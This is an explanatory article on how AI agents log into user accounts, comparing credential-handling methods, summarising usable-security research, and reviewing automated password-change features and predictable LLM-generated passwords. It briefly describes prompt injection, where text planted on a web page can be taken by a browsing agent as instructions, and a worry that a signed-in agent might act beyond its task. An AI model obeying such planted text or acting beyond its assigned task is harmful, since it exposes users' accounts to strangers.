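# AI Agents and Logins: How Agents Handle Passwords, Codes and Consent, and Whether They Ease or Worsen the Burden of Security

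## How logging in works and what changes when an AI agent does it

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as clicking, typing or calling other programs, to carry out a user's task. People now use agents to shop, move money, book travel and write code, and much of that work requires logging in. Logins use passwords, codes and prompts to keep out everyone but the account holder, but many account holders find these steps tiresome enough to dodge. An agent could handle the steps for them, though it could also leave their passwords in more places where a thief might find them. Much depends on how the agent logs in, and people use several quite different methods.

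Suppose a traveller needs to move her flight from Thursday to Friday. The airline must first check that she is the customer she claims to be, which is called authentication. Authorization determines what she may do after that, such as change her own booking but not another passenger's. A credential is anything that proves her right to enter, such as a password, a code or a cryptographic key.

### An ordinary login, step by step

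The traveller opens the airline's website and types her password. A well-run airline can check it without keeping a copy. When she first chose the password, the site combined it with a random value, called a salt, and put the two through a hash function, a calculation that is easy to run but impractical to reverse. The site stored the salt and the result, called the hash, and discarded the password. At each login, it repeats the calculation on what she types and checks whether the result matches the stored hash.

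*Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025) sets out the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) rules for logins of this kind. Its chapter on credentials, *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, requires salted hashing and recommends that each calculation use as much computing effort as the site can manage, so that a thief who has stolen the whole file needs a lot of computing for every guess. To limit guessing on the login page, the site must disable the password after at most 100 wrong attempts in a row.

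Next the site asks for a one-time code, a short code valid for one login. If the code comes from an app, the traveller's phone and the airline's server hold the same secret key, and each combines it with the current time to compute the same digits, usually six. A match shows that whoever is logging in has the phone. Under the NIST rules, the time value must change at least every two minutes, and the server may accept each code only once. If the code comes by text message, the server sends a random number, and the login expires unless she completes it within ten minutes.

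Either way, she copies the digits by hand, and nothing ties them to the page where she enters them. A fake airline site can collect the code and pass it straight to the real one. This is why NIST does not count one-time codes as resistant to phishing, the practice of luring people into giving credentials to an impostor. Because the code isn't tied to a page, she can also read it out to a helper, human or software.

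Once both checks succeed, the site sets a cookie, a small piece of text that her browser stores and sends back with every later request. The cookie contains a long random secret, and she has a signed-in session for as long as the site accepts it. NIST's *Session Management* justifies this on the grounds that people who had to present credentials continually would find workarounds that defeated the check. From then on, however, the airline is checking the browser and no longer the person. To limit the risk, one timer ends the session after a fixed period and another ends it after a period without activity. The inactivity timer is less effective when software is operating the browser, because the software's activity resets it whether or not anyone is at the desk.

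### Kinds of proof

Security specialists sort credentials into three factors: something you know, such as a password; something you have, such as a phone; and something you are, such as a fingerprint. Multi-factor authentication requires at least two different factors, so a password plus a code from a phone qualifies, but two passwords do not. Two readings of the same fingerprint or face never match perfectly, so a sensor has to accept any reading that is close enough. NIST allows at most one false match in 10,000 and accepts a fingerprint or face only in combination with a physical device.

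A passkey replaces the typed secret with a cryptographic key held on the user's device. *Web Authentication* (2026), a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), describes the procedure. When the traveller registers, her device creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one and gives the airline the public one. At login the airline sends a random challenge, which her browser passes to the device along with the site's address. The device signs the challenge with the private key only after she approves with a touch, a fingerprint, her face or a PIN. The airline then checks the signature against the public key. Because the signature also covers the site's address, a passkey made for the airline does not work on a look-alike page. Under the standard, the private key should stay hidden even from the device's owner, so the traveller could not read it out to an agent.

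W3C calls the touch or fingerprint an "authorization gesture", and its purpose is to make a person take part. NIST has a matching requirement, authentication intent, whose stated aim is to stop malicious software on a computer from using someone's credentials without their knowledge. Even an agent that isn't malicious is in the same technical position as that software, because it can operate everything on the screen but can't touch the sensor.

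The barrier is only partial. Many passkeys now sync between devices through a cloud service, and some providers let users share them with other people. NIST's *Syncable Authenticators* acknowledges that a determined user can share any kind of credential. The user also makes the gesture only at login. After that, the browser holds a cookie, and whatever controls the browser can act as freely as it could after a password login.

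Programs have their own credentials. Many services offer an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that other software can use instead of the web pages made for people. An API key is a string that a program sends with its requests to show that it may use those commands. An access token is a string that lets a program use part of an account without the password. Its scope is the list of things it permits, such as reading a calendar but not changing it. In NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agents and identity, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo point out that an API key doesn't prove who is using it, because anyone who obtains the string can send it. The common "bearer" form of access token has the same weakness, though a scope can limit what it permits. Developers often leave both keys and tokens in readable configuration files and logs.

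A passkey login is evidence that someone was there to touch the device, but an access token can stay valid long after the user has left, and NIST forbids services from treating a token alone as a sign that the user is present.

### How an agent works a web page

Ordinary software follows steps that a programmer fixed in advance. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the online identity standards body OpenID Foundation, explains that in an agent, the model makes decisions while it runs and the system acts on them. OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers, describes the usual cycle. A controlling program sends the model the user's request and a screenshot, and the model returns one or more actions, such as clicking, scrolling or typing. The program carries them out and sends back a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats until the model returns no further actions.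 Google's *Computer use* describes the same loop for its Gemini models. Some agents instead write short scripts that read the page's underlying text and structure, which is often faster on long tasks.

The airline receives all of this as clicks and keystrokes in a browser. The model's input includes everything on the page, so a stranger can plant text there in the hope that the model will take it for an instruction. This is called prompt injection.

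The model can type into any box, so the agent's developers decide whether it should type into a password box. OpenAI advises developers to let the agent log in without asking again if the user has asked for that site and clearly allowed the login in the original request. It also recommends that the agent stop and ask the user immediately before confirming a payment, and let the user complete the last step of a password change. Other developers may set different rules.

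### Five ways into the account

The traveller now asks an agent to move her Thursday flight to Friday morning for no more than $80 extra. The agent can find flights without any credentials, but it has to get into her account to change the ticket.

She can log in herself. The agent stops at the login page, she types the password and the code, and the agent then continues in the session she has opened. The agent does the searching and fills in the forms, but she still does every security step. Her password stays out of the model's input as long as the agent takes no screenshots while she types.

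Or she can tell the agent her password and let it log in for her. She then has to supply only the code, or nothing if the agent can read her messages. Fisher and Galluzzo at NIST write that handing credentials to agents has quickly become common, and they call credential sharing "a bad idea in all contexts", mainly because nobody can establish afterwards who did what. Another, simpler problem is that the password is now in the text the model works from, and perhaps in a saved conversation, and it gives access to the whole account until she changes it.

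An agent that works in the traveller's own browser may not need to log in. If she signed in to the airline yesterday and the session is still open, the browser already has the cookie, and the site lets the agent in without a password, as it would her. This is probably the least trouble for her of the five, but it may also give the agent the widest reach, because the same browser is likely to hold open sessions for her email and shopping accounts. NIST raises a similar concern about agents that people run on their own computers under their own user accounts, where the agent can do whatever the user is allowed to do.

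A password manager, a program that stores passwords in an encrypted vault and fills them in on the right site, can log an agent in without showing the password to the model. The agent asks for an airline login, for example, the user approves, and the manager fills in the form. NIST already requires sites to accept password managers, a rule written for human users that now also helps agents.

The airline could also give the agent an access token. She logs in on the airline's own page and agrees to a scope, such as viewing and changing bookings, and the agent receives a token limited to that scope. The agent never has her password, and she can cancel the token without changing the password. But this works only if the airline has built an interface for outside programs and lets agents use it, which is generally still far off. According to FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions*,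 today's login systems assume a human user, and users may have to expose their credentials to agents because they have no better option. The alliance, an industry body that also works on passkey technology, set up a working group on the problem only in April 2026 (FIDO Alliance, 2026).

### Delegation and impersonation

In most of these arrangements, the airline does not know that an agent is involved. It receives the traveller's password or cookie, and its records show that the traveller changed her flight. This is called impersonation because the agent uses the user's own login. The user has agreed to this, so the term does not imply fraud here. With delegation, the service can tell that an agent is acting and for whom.

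The distinction between impersonation and delegation is older than the current wave of agents. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues drew it for any two parties, A and B, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an internet standard for trading one token for another. If A impersonates B, then within some defined limits A has B's rights and is indistinguishable from B. If B delegates to A, A keeps its own identity, and everyone understands that A is representing B.

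Suppose the agent books Friday evening instead of Friday morning, and the airline charges a fee to change the flight. Under impersonation, the airline's log doesn't show whether the traveller misclicked or the agent misunderstood her. South calls this an accountability gap and considers it nearly impossible to tell a browser agent's actions from the user's. Delegation would let the airline record both names, set tighter limits for the agent than for the customer, or block the agent entirely. I expect some agent makers would not want airlines to have that last power.

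Delegation requires a token that names both the user and the agent. Jones and colleagues also allow tokens that identify only the user, and a service that receives one of these cannot tell the agent from the user. The standard has a field for naming the agent, but McGuinness (2026) finds in a draft proposal, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, that existing specifications define no consistent way to use it across the main types of token.

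### Four questions for comparing the cases

A login method can hide the password well and still give the agent full access to the account, so methods can't be ranked on a single scale from safe to unsafe. Four questions cover the differences that matter.

1. What effort does the user save? The cost to reduce is security friction: the time, memory, interruption and failed attempts that security steps demand. An agent that waits for the traveller to type her code has removed very little of it.
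2. Where is the secret kept? It may be in her head, in an encrypted vault, in a cookie, in a configuration file or in the transcript of a chat, and each of these is open to different people and programs.
3. What human check remains? A passkey gesture shows that someone agreed to a login. An approval request, a prompt to allow or refuse one particular step, can come later, when the agent is about to pay. With an open session there may be no check at all.
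4. How much harm follows if the agent errs or someone tricks it? A token limited to bookings puts a ticket and a fee at risk. A browser signed in to everything also exposes her email, and with it the password-reset links for most of her other accounts.

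## Why people avoid security steps

People avoided security steps long before AI agents could log in for them. They reuse passwords, write them on paper and lend them to colleagues. Research since the late 1990s suggests that security rules cause much of this behavior. Each rule takes time and memory from people who are trying to do something else, and beyond a certain point they stop complying. Security departments tended to blame carelessness and respond with stricter rules.

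### How strict rules weaken passwords

*The Great Authentication Fatigue* (Sasse, Steves and colleagues, 2014) traces the study of usable security to two papers from 1999, including Adams and Sasse's "Users Are Not the Enemy". Adams and Sasse collected 139 questionnaires, about half from staff at a technology company, then interviewed 30 people at that company and at a construction firm.

Half of the questionnaire respondents wrote their passwords down in some form. Half linked their passwords through a common element, and many kept up with the rules by varying it (name1, name2, name3). But people mixed up the versions and then wrote those down too. Forced changes led staff to choose simpler passwords and disclose them more often, although they are meant to limit the damage from a password stolen unnoticed.

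Ignorance also played a part. One employee thought a wife's maiden name made a safe password because a stranger was unlikely to guess it. Evidently nobody had explained that guessing software runs through lists of names. But staff at the construction firm, who could see the threats for themselves, took excellent care of their own passwords. The percentages come from a small group of people who chose to answer a web questionnaire, so they are a poor guide to the wider population. The interviews are more useful because they show people breaking one rule to keep another.

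### Twenty-five accounts, six or seven passwords

A questionnaire records only what people remember and admit. *A Large-Scale Study of Web Password Habits* (Florêncio and Herley, 2007) measured behaviour directly, through an optional component in a Microsoft browser toolbar. Users activated 544,960 copies between July and October 2006. When someone submitted a password, the component stored a hash of it on that person's computer and compared it with whatever the person typed afterwards. If the person typed the same password at a new site, the component sent Microsoft the sites' addresses and an estimate of the password's strength, but not the password or its hash.

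The average user had 6.5 passwords and used each at 3.9 sites. Multiplying the two gives about 25 accounts. A similar multiplication for the first 24 hours after installation gives 8.11 passwords typed per day.

These are rough estimates. Someone who tried three old passwords before getting into a site was counted as using all three there. Passwords used at only one site triggered no report, so the average of 3.9 leaves them out. On the other hand, the toolbar missed logins on a second computer. The figures are also twenty years old and describe people who downloaded toolbars, who were probably more active online than most.

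Users seem to have matched password strength only loosely to the value of the account. Florêncio and Herley measured strength in bits, with each additional bit doubling the number of possible combinations. *New York Times* passwords averaged 37.9 bits and PayPal passwords 42.0. Passwords for the investment firm Fidelity averaged only 39.9, slightly below the average for all sites. Passwords for Microsoft's staff email, where the company enforced strict rules, averaged 51.4.

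People seem to reuse passwords mainly so that they have fewer to remember. Sasse and colleagues describe a two-week diary study by Hayashi and Hong in which participants preferred reusing an old password to creating a new one and writing it down. Even with so few passwords to remember, about 4.3% of the Yahoo users in Florêncio and Herley's data forgot theirs within three months.

When people reuse a password, a thief who steals it from one site can use it on others. In January 2010, Twitter made millions of users change their passwords after attackers tried credentials stolen from a file-sharing site. Identity Week's *FIDO Alliance champions widespread passkey adoption on World Passkey Day 2025* (2025) summarises a 2025 survey for the FIDO Alliance, in which over 35% of people in five countries reported losing control of at least one account in the past year because of password weaknesses.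 That figure includes weaknesses other than reuse, and it depends on people knowing how the thief got in. In the same survey, 47% said they would abandon a purchase if they had forgotten the password, so shops have their own reasons to want easier logins.

### A limited budget of effort

For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or did not follow security policies. The employees weighed the personal burden of complying against the benefit to themselves. Beautement and colleagues compared their tolerance to a budget, with every password change, encrypted file and software update using up some of it. Once it is used up, staff look for ways around further demands, and may do so even when a new rule is sensible.

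*Designing for the Human Element in Security*, a set of slides on this work, adds that the burden people perceive matters more than the burden that could be measured, and that it builds up from task to task. A security department can therefore exhaust employees with rules that each look reasonable on their own. Seventeen interviews can suggest how this happens but can't show how common it is. *Comply or die is dead*, an analysis of interviews with 126 employees, also traces rule-breaking to a perceived conflict between security and productive work.

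For *Authentication Diary Study* (Steves, Chisnell and colleagues, 2014), NIST, the agency behind the US login rules, asked 25 of its own employees to write down every login over 24 hours and then interviewed them. The 23 who returned their diaries on time recorded 528 logins, an average of 23 per person, with individual totals from 4 to 40. Forty-eight logins (9.1%) ran into problems, half of them typing mistakes. That 9.1% is within the range in *A Study of Authentication in Daily Life*, where systems wrongly rejected between 3% and 12% of valid attempts, depending on the type of login.

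Several participants were surprised that the count was as low as 23 logins a day, and some had asked for extra forms beforehand. The interruptions seem to have bothered them more than the time the logins took. NIST's computers locked after 15 minutes without activity, and one employee described keeping a mental timer to type something every ten minutes. Another had to leave their desk to fetch a device that generates login codes, met a colleague in the corridor, and came back less sure of what they had planned to write in a message.

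Steves and colleagues report that most of the staff accepted their employer's need for security and looked for ways to live with it. They saved up tasks that needed the same login. Some stopped checking email from home. Others turned down an agency laptop because it would require one login for the encrypted disk and another for Windows. Without one, they couldn't be reached on business trips. Ignorance is an unlikely explanation for these shortcuts, because 13 of the 23 staff were researchers with computer science training or jobs. The study covered one day at one agency, so it can't be used to estimate a national average.

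Four employees used fingerprint readers instead of typing passwords, but the passwords behind the readers still expired every 90 days. Users then had to find the old password, usually on a piece of paper in a drawer, change it, write down the new one and register the finger again. An agent that fills in a login could likewise leave its user with a password that she no longer types but still has to keep track of and change.

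### Herley's case for ignoring the advice

People might even be right to ignore security advice. Herley (2009) argued in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* that the burden of following much of this advice outweighs the benefit to users.

If an attack harms a fraction *p* of users each year and each victim loses *H* in money or time, advice that lowers the risk by Δ*p* saves the average user Δ*p* × *H* a year. It makes sense to follow the advice only if the effort is worth less than that. Everyone has to make the effort, even though it helps only those who would have become victims. If the attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim needs ten hours to sort things out, the average loss is six minutes per user per year. Even advice that stopped the attack completely would have to take less than one second a day to be worth following.

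Herley then worked out the price of a minute a day, spent reading web addresses to spot fake sites.

1. He counted 180 million adults online in the United States and valued their time at $14.50 an hour, twice the minimum wage. An hour from all of them was worth about $2.6 billion.
2. A minute a day adds up to just over six hours a year, or $15.9 billion for the whole group.
3. He and Florêncio had earlier put direct US losses from phishing at $60 million a year, about 33 cents per user.

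The precaution would therefore cost around 265 times as much as the thefts. The result hardly changes if both sides are counted in time, which avoids valuing a minute of someone's evening at a wage. Herley used an estimate that phishing caught 0.37% of users a year. If each victim loses ten hours, that averages 2.2 minutes per user, compared with 365 minutes for following the advice. The advice would break even on time only if phishing caught about 61% of users every year.

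Users had even less reason to bother because banks bore much of the loss. US rules limited a customer's liability to $50 for unauthorised transfers reported within two days of discovery, and several large financial firms promised full refunds.

Herley agrees that strong, separate passwords are better than weak, shared ones. He also concedes that nobody knew how many accounts were lost to weak or reused passwords, so his calculation works for phishing but can't be completed for most password rules. Thieves also took the $60 million while banks were blocking fraud and at least some users were being careful, so we can't use that figure to work out what they would take if everybody stopped taking these precautions.

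The usual reply to Herley is that careless users don't bear all the harm themselves. Grossklags, Johnson and Christin (2010) modelled a group of one well-informed expert and several short-sighted users whose choices affect one another. In one version, the least careful member determines how safe everyone is, much as an intruder may need only one employee's login to get into an office network. Herley himself later gave an example in *More is Not the Answer* (2016). The theft of master keys from the security company RSA began when an employee clicked on a malicious link. RSA made the code-generating devices that some NIST staff struggled with, so the click endangered many people besides that employee.

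This reply is convincing for workplaces. It weakens the phishing calculation less, because the $60 million already includes losses that fell on banks. But it shows that a choice can suit the user and harm others. A customer whose bank refunds every theft has little reason to take precautions, and the bank has to recover the money from somewhere.

The same reasoning applies to agents. Giving an agent a login saves the user some effort every time, while the harm is probably rare and may fall on a bank, an employer or the people whose messages are in her inbox. She can have good reasons to accept an arrangement that a security specialist would reject.

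### Whether people choose a second code

Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson (2018), in *Dancing Pigs or Externalities*, used real money to test how rational such choices are. They invited 150 people from Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs to log in daily to a mock bank account holding up to $5. Every evening a script picked accounts at random and emptied them. Participants could turn on multi-factor authentication, in this case a code sent by text message. They knew both the risk of a break-in (1%, 20% or 50%) and the share of break-ins the code would prevent (50% or 90%). The researchers timed the logins and used each person's estimated wage to convert that time into money.

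For an account with the full $5, the code was worth an average of 2.5 cents per draw at the lowest risk and protection, and $2.25 at the highest. Somewhat more than half of the participants made the more profitable choice. At the middle level of risk, the share who did so rose from 58% in the first round to 69% in the second. People turned on the code more often when the risk was higher, as Herley would expect, but those facing the lowest risk were far less likely to make the more profitable choice.

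Habit influenced participants' choices more than calculation did. Earlier behaviour accounted for about 35% of the variation in their choices, and knowing how long the code would take accounted for about 15%. Participants tended to stick with their first decision. If agent users do the same, the login method an agent offers on its first day may matter more than later warnings. Outside the experiment, nobody tells customers the odds of a break-in, so their decisions are probably less well informed than the participants' were.

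Redmiles and colleagues also used their data to estimate the effect of urging everyone to turn on the code. They concluded that the time wasted could outweigh the savings, but that encouraging only people who were at high risk or could log in quickly could produce a gain. This supports Herley's objection to universal advice, but not the idea that users should ignore all advice.

People seem especially likely to avoid security steps they have to repeat. *Examining the Adoption and Abandonment of Security, Privacy, and Identity Theft Protection* reports a survey of 902 US adults about 30 practices that experts recommend. Practices that run automatically after setup, and those that people simply have to remember, were both more popular than practices that require repeated action, such as two-factor login. A second factor can also fail after someone adopts it, for example when they get a flood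 of login prompts and accept one just to make them stop.

### Lending a password

Some people avoid a security step by getting someone else to do it. A woman may pay the household bills through her husband's account, a carer may order prescriptions through an elderly man's account, and an assistant may book flights through a manager's. The account owner wants another person to do a task, but the service provides only one login, so the owner shares the password. Most people would call this delegation, but technically it is impersonation, because the helper is logged in as the owner.

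Adams and Sasse found a workplace version of this problem. The technology company gave each employee an individual password, partly so that it could trace who had done what. Staff who worked in teams thought shared passwords would suit the work better, and some told colleagues their own despite the rule. The construction firm instead gave departments group passwords, and employees strongly objected to having personal information such as email behind them. In both places people had a fairly clear idea of what they were willing to share, but the login system didn't let them share only that.

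The company's tracing didn't work well either. Most employees had never considered that anyone might track their actions. One who had considered it used other people's passwords for certain transactions, so that those people would get the blame if anything went wrong.

A lent password opens the whole account until the owner changes it, and by Florêncio and Herley's average, lending one reused password gives access to about four sites. When one person lends a password to another, trust makes up for some of the risk. The carer knows the man whose prescriptions she orders, can phone him if something looks odd, and could lose her job if she misused his password. An agent may be able to stop and ask, but it has no job to lose, and a stranger's text on a web page can mislead it in ways that would not fool the carer.

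Lending passwords also weakens people's defences against fraud. Where support staff regularly ask for passwords, a thief who phones and claims to be from support sounds normal. People who get used to typing passwords into a chat with an agent may be just as slow to notice a fake agent. Some were used to sharing passwords with software before agents arrived, because they had given their bank passwords to budgeting software.

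### What designers changed

In *More is Not the Answer*, Herley estimates that if two billion people each spend five seconds a day typing passwords, they use up 1,389 working years every day. He recommends asking for users' effort only as a last resort, when the service can't do the work itself. Strict password rules, for example, are mainly meant to slow down a thief who has stolen a file of hashed passwords and can make guesses without going through the login page. If the site guards that file properly, a password only has to withstand the few guesses that the login page allows. Herley also doubts that the rules measure strength at all, since some password meters rated "Pa$$w0rd" as very strong.

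NIST has gradually come to a similar view. The 2017 edition of its *Digital Identity Guidelines* advised sites against scheduled password changes, which had been a burden for NIST's own employees, and against composition rules, which demand a mixture of capitals, digits and symbols. The fourth revision, released in July 2025 (NIST, 2025), still opposes scheduled changes and now forbids composition rules outright, as the security website Rolling Thunder Security points out. Sites must instead check new passwords against a blocklist, according to *NIST password guidelines* (Vicente, 2026), a summary for corporate security teams. The guidelines cover logins to government services, but many other organisations copy them. Even so, Vicente was still warning companies that enforce 90-day changes in March 2026.

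The revision does ask for more in one respect, because Temoshok and colleagues raise the minimum length from eight characters to 15 when a password is the only proof of identity. Eight are still enough when the site also asks for a second factor. Fifteen characters are tiresome to type on a phone, but they make little difference to someone whose password manager fills them in.

Password managers store passwords and fill them in, which makes it realistic to use a different one for every site. Steves and colleagues recommended them to employers in 2014, when even technically minded staff rarely used them. Only 2 of the 528 logins in the NIST diaries involved a manager that filled in the password, and another 13 used a password saved in the browser or a similar program. One NIST employee wanted all the passwords "in one bucket". The drawback of keeping them together is that anyone who gets into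 the vault has them all.

Single sign-on reduces the number of logins. The user signs in once with an employer or a large provider, and other services accept that provider's confirmation. NIST's staff favoured it over other remedies, but it has helped less than its supporters hoped because many systems do not use it. Sasse and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Inglesant and Sasse in which employees still had more passwords than they could manage after their organisations had introduced it. Like a password vault, single sign-on also makes a compromise of the main login more damaging.

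Passkeys leave nothing to remember or type. FIDO Alliance (2026) estimated in May that 5 billion were in use. Expert Insights' *Passkeys Are Twice As Successful As Other Authentication Methods, Says FIDO* (2025) reported the alliance's estimate for consumer accounts the previous autumn as about 3 billion. These are counts of passkeys, and one person can have dozens. In the alliance's survey of 11,000 consumers in ten countries, 90% had heard of passkeys and 75% had enabled at least one. The share who had enabled one was 69% in 2025, and only 40% now use passkeys on most of their accounts, according to Descope (2026), which sells login software. These figures may somewhat overstate awareness and use, because the alliance promotes passkeys and conducted its survey online.

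Passkeys appear to save people a lot of effort. The FIDO Alliance's 2025 index, which uses data from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, PayPal and others, shows a 73% drop in login time. Mobile ID World's *FIDO Alliance Reports 3 Billion Passkeys in Use* puts the success rate of passkey logins at 93%. The data come from companies that chose to introduce passkeys, so other sites may do less well.

Passkeys are awkward for people who share an account. An elderly man can read his password to his carer over the phone, but with a passkey he has to find out whether his provider lets him share it, or else be there to touch the sensor each time she logs in. Many sites still accept passwords too, and while they do, people who want help with an account will probably keep sharing their passwords.

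## Software that changes and creates passwords for the user

A user who learns that thieves have her password must find the right settings page, choose a new password and save it, and many people put this off. Software could do all of it for her, which is Google's case for a feature in its Chrome browser. PrimeTel's *Google Chrome to introduce automatic password updates for enhanced security* quotes Google as saying that people don't do what annoys them and that automatic password change is "a win for safety, as well as usability". When the feature works, it saves nearly all the effort, but so far it covers few websites, and a rival from Apple failed more often than it succeeded for its testers. AI models are also bad at inventing passwords, which matters if the software leaves that to them.

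### One click in Chrome

In May 2025, Google announced that automated password change would launch later that year for some websites. Google's *Optimizations for Automated Password Change*, a guide for website developers, explains the procedure.

1. Each time a user logs in somewhere or stores a new password, Chrome looks for that username and password in lists from known data breaches. It compares encrypted versions, so Google never sees the originals.
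2. If there is a match and Chrome supports the site, it may offer to change the password.
3. If the user accepts, Chrome opens the site's password-change page in the background.
4. Chrome generates a strong new password, fills in the form and submits it.
5. It saves the new password in Google Password Manager, which copies it to the user's other devices.

The AI model has a fairly small part in this. A source file in Chromium, the open-source project on which Chrome is based, lists the model's steps: confirm that the user is logged in, find what to click to open the form, find the submit button, and check the result.

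The offer to change the password comes at login, after the user has dealt with the current password and any one-time code, so the model starts from a session that she opened. She makes one decision and can cancel while the change is running. OpenAI is more cautious and advises developers to leave the last step of a password change to the user.

The feature is for desktop computers, and Google's help page *Automated password change* says it is available only to adults in the United States and on a limited number of English-language sites. Users must also sync Chrome with a Google account and have at least one password saved there. These requirements exclude people who keep their passwords on paper, who may need the help most. While the feature runs, Google receives the address, title and content of the page. On consumer accounts, the default setting also lets Google use data from the feature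 to improve its AI models, and human reviewers may read some of it.

### Why earlier password changers covered few sites

Password managers tried changing passwords for users long before AI agents did. In December 2014, Dashlane introduced a one-click password changer that worked on just over 70 sites (MacRumors, *Dashlane Introduces 'Password Changer', Allowing Users to Change Multiple Passwords*, 2014). LastPass released one the same week for 75 sites, including Facebook, Amazon and Dropbox (MacRumors, *LastPass Debuts 'Auto-Password Change' Feature for Easy Password Changes*, 2014).

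The first version of Dashlane's password changer ran on the company's servers and had trouble with two-factor logins and the extra checks sites make when a login looks unusual. In 2021 Dashlane rebuilt it to run on the user's own device, but it still covered only about 100 sites. Android Central's *Dashlane's new password changer automatically strengthens your pwned logins with one click* explains that the steps for changing a password on Twitter differed from those on Netflix, so Dashlane had to fit the tool to each site. The company withdrew it in September 2022, having found it "prone to breaking" whenever sites changed their forms (Dashlane, 2022). LastPass no longer offers automatic changes either. Alejandra, from its support staff, told a customer to make the change on the website and let LastPass generate and save the new password.

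An AI model that can read a page shouldn't need separate instructions for every site, and it may still work when a button moves. But Krause, Suray and colleagues (2025) catalogued other obstacles across 111 popular websites in *An Analysis of the Security, Usability, and Automation Capabilities*. Between September 2024 and February 2025 they opened an account on each, and two researchers independently changed and reset the password.

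Some sites put the password-change form as many as six clicks deep. Many didn't display their password rules, so software has to guess what they will accept. Most forms lacked the hidden labels that identify the boxes for the old and new passwords to a browser, and Google says its feature needs these labels to work reliably. Some sites demanded a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep software out) or another proof of identity, because software that logs in and immediately changes the password looks much like a thief taking over the account.

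Results for banks may be better or worse than for the sites tested, because Krause and colleagues had to skip 291 of the 402 highest-ranked sites, including any that required a subscription, a contract or a passport.

Websites could make the job easier. In 2018 an Apple engineer proposed that every site use a standard address to direct browsers to its password-change page. The main browsers adopted the idea, but few of the 111 sites had. The address also gives software only a starting point. Dashlane proposed going further, with a protocol in which the password manager would send the username, the old password and the new one, and the site would make the change. The password manager would then hardly need an AI model to read the site's pages.

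### Apple's version and Google's next one

Apple announced its own password changer in June 2026. After a single tap, Apple's AI and the Safari browser sign in to each site and replace weak or stolen passwords, according to MacRumors' *Apple Passwords Can Now Automatically Fix Weak and Compromised Passwords* (2026). iCulture's *Wachtwoorden-app in iOS 27 gaat voor jou je onveilige wachtwoorden fixen* reports that the app first shows how many passwords it can change and includes only accounts where it can automate the whole process.

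Even with that selection, the feature did poorly. *Agentic Password Updates* (Tsai, 2026) collects reports from two reviewers. Dan Moren tried the public test version in July, and it updated 5 of the 18 passwords it had offered to change. Jason Snell reported a success rate of about 8%. Two people's results can't establish an average. In September, Apple left the feature out of the first releases of its new phone and Mac software and promised it for a later update. iCulture's *Apple stelt handige Wachtwoorden-functie van iOS 27 uit* notes that Apple gave no public reason and that the test version had failed too often in the outlet's own trials.

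Apple's software has a harder task than Chrome's because it works through a list of saved accounts and must sign in to each site itself. It may encounter a code or CAPTCHA that a Chrome user has already dealt with, which could explain some of the failures.

Google now seems likely to face the same difficulty. Venkat's *Chrome prepares new Glic-powered password change flow* describes a code change that connects Chrome's "Change password" button to its built-in agent. Clubic's *Sur Chrome, l'IA de Google pourrait bientôt changer vos mots de passe* reports that in August 2026 a tester found a "Change it for me" button in an experimental version of the browser. The button covers weak and reused passwords as well as stolen ones. That would be a real gain, because Chrome could replace a reused password before a thief steals it. But the button didn't work yet. According to Melablog's *Google Chrome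 presto potrebbe cambiare password senza il tuo consenso*, the password manager stalled on a processing screen and then showed an error message that it couldn't update the password.

### When a change fails halfway

A password exists in two places, as a hash on the website and as a copy in the user's password manager. If the software updates only one of them, the copy no longer opens the account. She can't rely on her memory either, because the software chose the new password and she has probably never seen it.

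This can happen when the site accepts the new password but the browser crashes or fails to save it. Rob Mathers, whom Tsai quotes, still sometimes sees Safari fail to save generated passwords. The site may also reject the new password, perhaps because of a rule it didn't display, and the software may overwrite the old copy anyway. Chrome's model is supposed to catch this by checking the page after it submits the form. But most of the sites in Krause and colleagues' study didn't confirm that the change had succeeded, which leaves the model little to check.

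A careful design would save the new password before submitting it and keep the old one until a login with the new one succeeds. Google describes saving as the last step, so a crash just before that step could lock the user out unless Chrome keeps a temporary copy.

For most accounts, a lockout is only a nuisance, because the user can click "forgot password" and get a link by email. A reader of Tsai's blog pointed out that the email account that receives those links is an exception. A user who loses access to it may be unable to recover the others, so its password is probably worth changing by hand.

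Tsai also worries that the agent might do something unrelated to passwords while it is signed in as the user. The user might not notice an unwanted password change, since many of the 111 sites didn't notify users when their password changed. The failures that Moren and Snell reported were milder, because the software didn't change the passwords.

### Passwords that language models invent

Clubic raises another concern about Chrome's new button: studies have found flaws in AI-generated passwords. These flaws arise when a language model makes up the password itself. *Automated Password Change Using a Large Language Model for Website Navigation* (Scheuss, Villalta and colleagues, 2025) instead describes a procedure in which the browser generates the password, while the model navigates the site and verifies the result.

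A browser can create a password with a random generator, which is designed to make every character equally likely. A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text, and some continuations are far more likely than others. Prediction helps the model find a submit button with an unfamiliar label, but it makes the model's passwords easier to guess.

*Vibe Password Generation*, a study by the AI security company Irregular, shows how predictable passwords from language models can be. Irregular prompted Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with "Please generate a password" in 50 separate conversations. The model produced only 30 different passwords, and one of them, `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w`, came up 18 times. Most letters of the alphabet never appeared. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 began nearly every password with a "v", and almost half of those from Google's Gemini 3 Flash began with a "K" or "k".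 Schneier (2026) brought the study to a wider audience in February with *LLMs Generate Predictable Passwords*.

These passwords look excellent to a person. Several strength calculators also rated a typical one highly, at about 100 bits, because they score a password's characters without accounting for how it was chosen.

### Entropy, with an example

Entropy measures how unpredictable a choice is, in bits. If all the options are equally likely, it is the number of times you double 1 to reach the number of options, so eight options have three bits.

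A random generator that picks each of 16 characters from a set of 70 (52 letters, ten digits and eight symbols) can produce about 3 × 10²⁹ passwords, all equally likely. Each character adds 6.13 bits of entropy, for a total of about 98.

Suppose another program also writes 16-character passwords with capitals, digits and symbols, but always combines one of 8 openings, one of 8 middles and one of 16 endings. It can produce only 8 × 8 × 16 = 1,024 passwords, or 10 bits. A thief who knew the pattern and could make a million guesses a second would try them all in about a thousandth of a second. At the same rate, trying every password from the random generator would take around ten quadrillion years.

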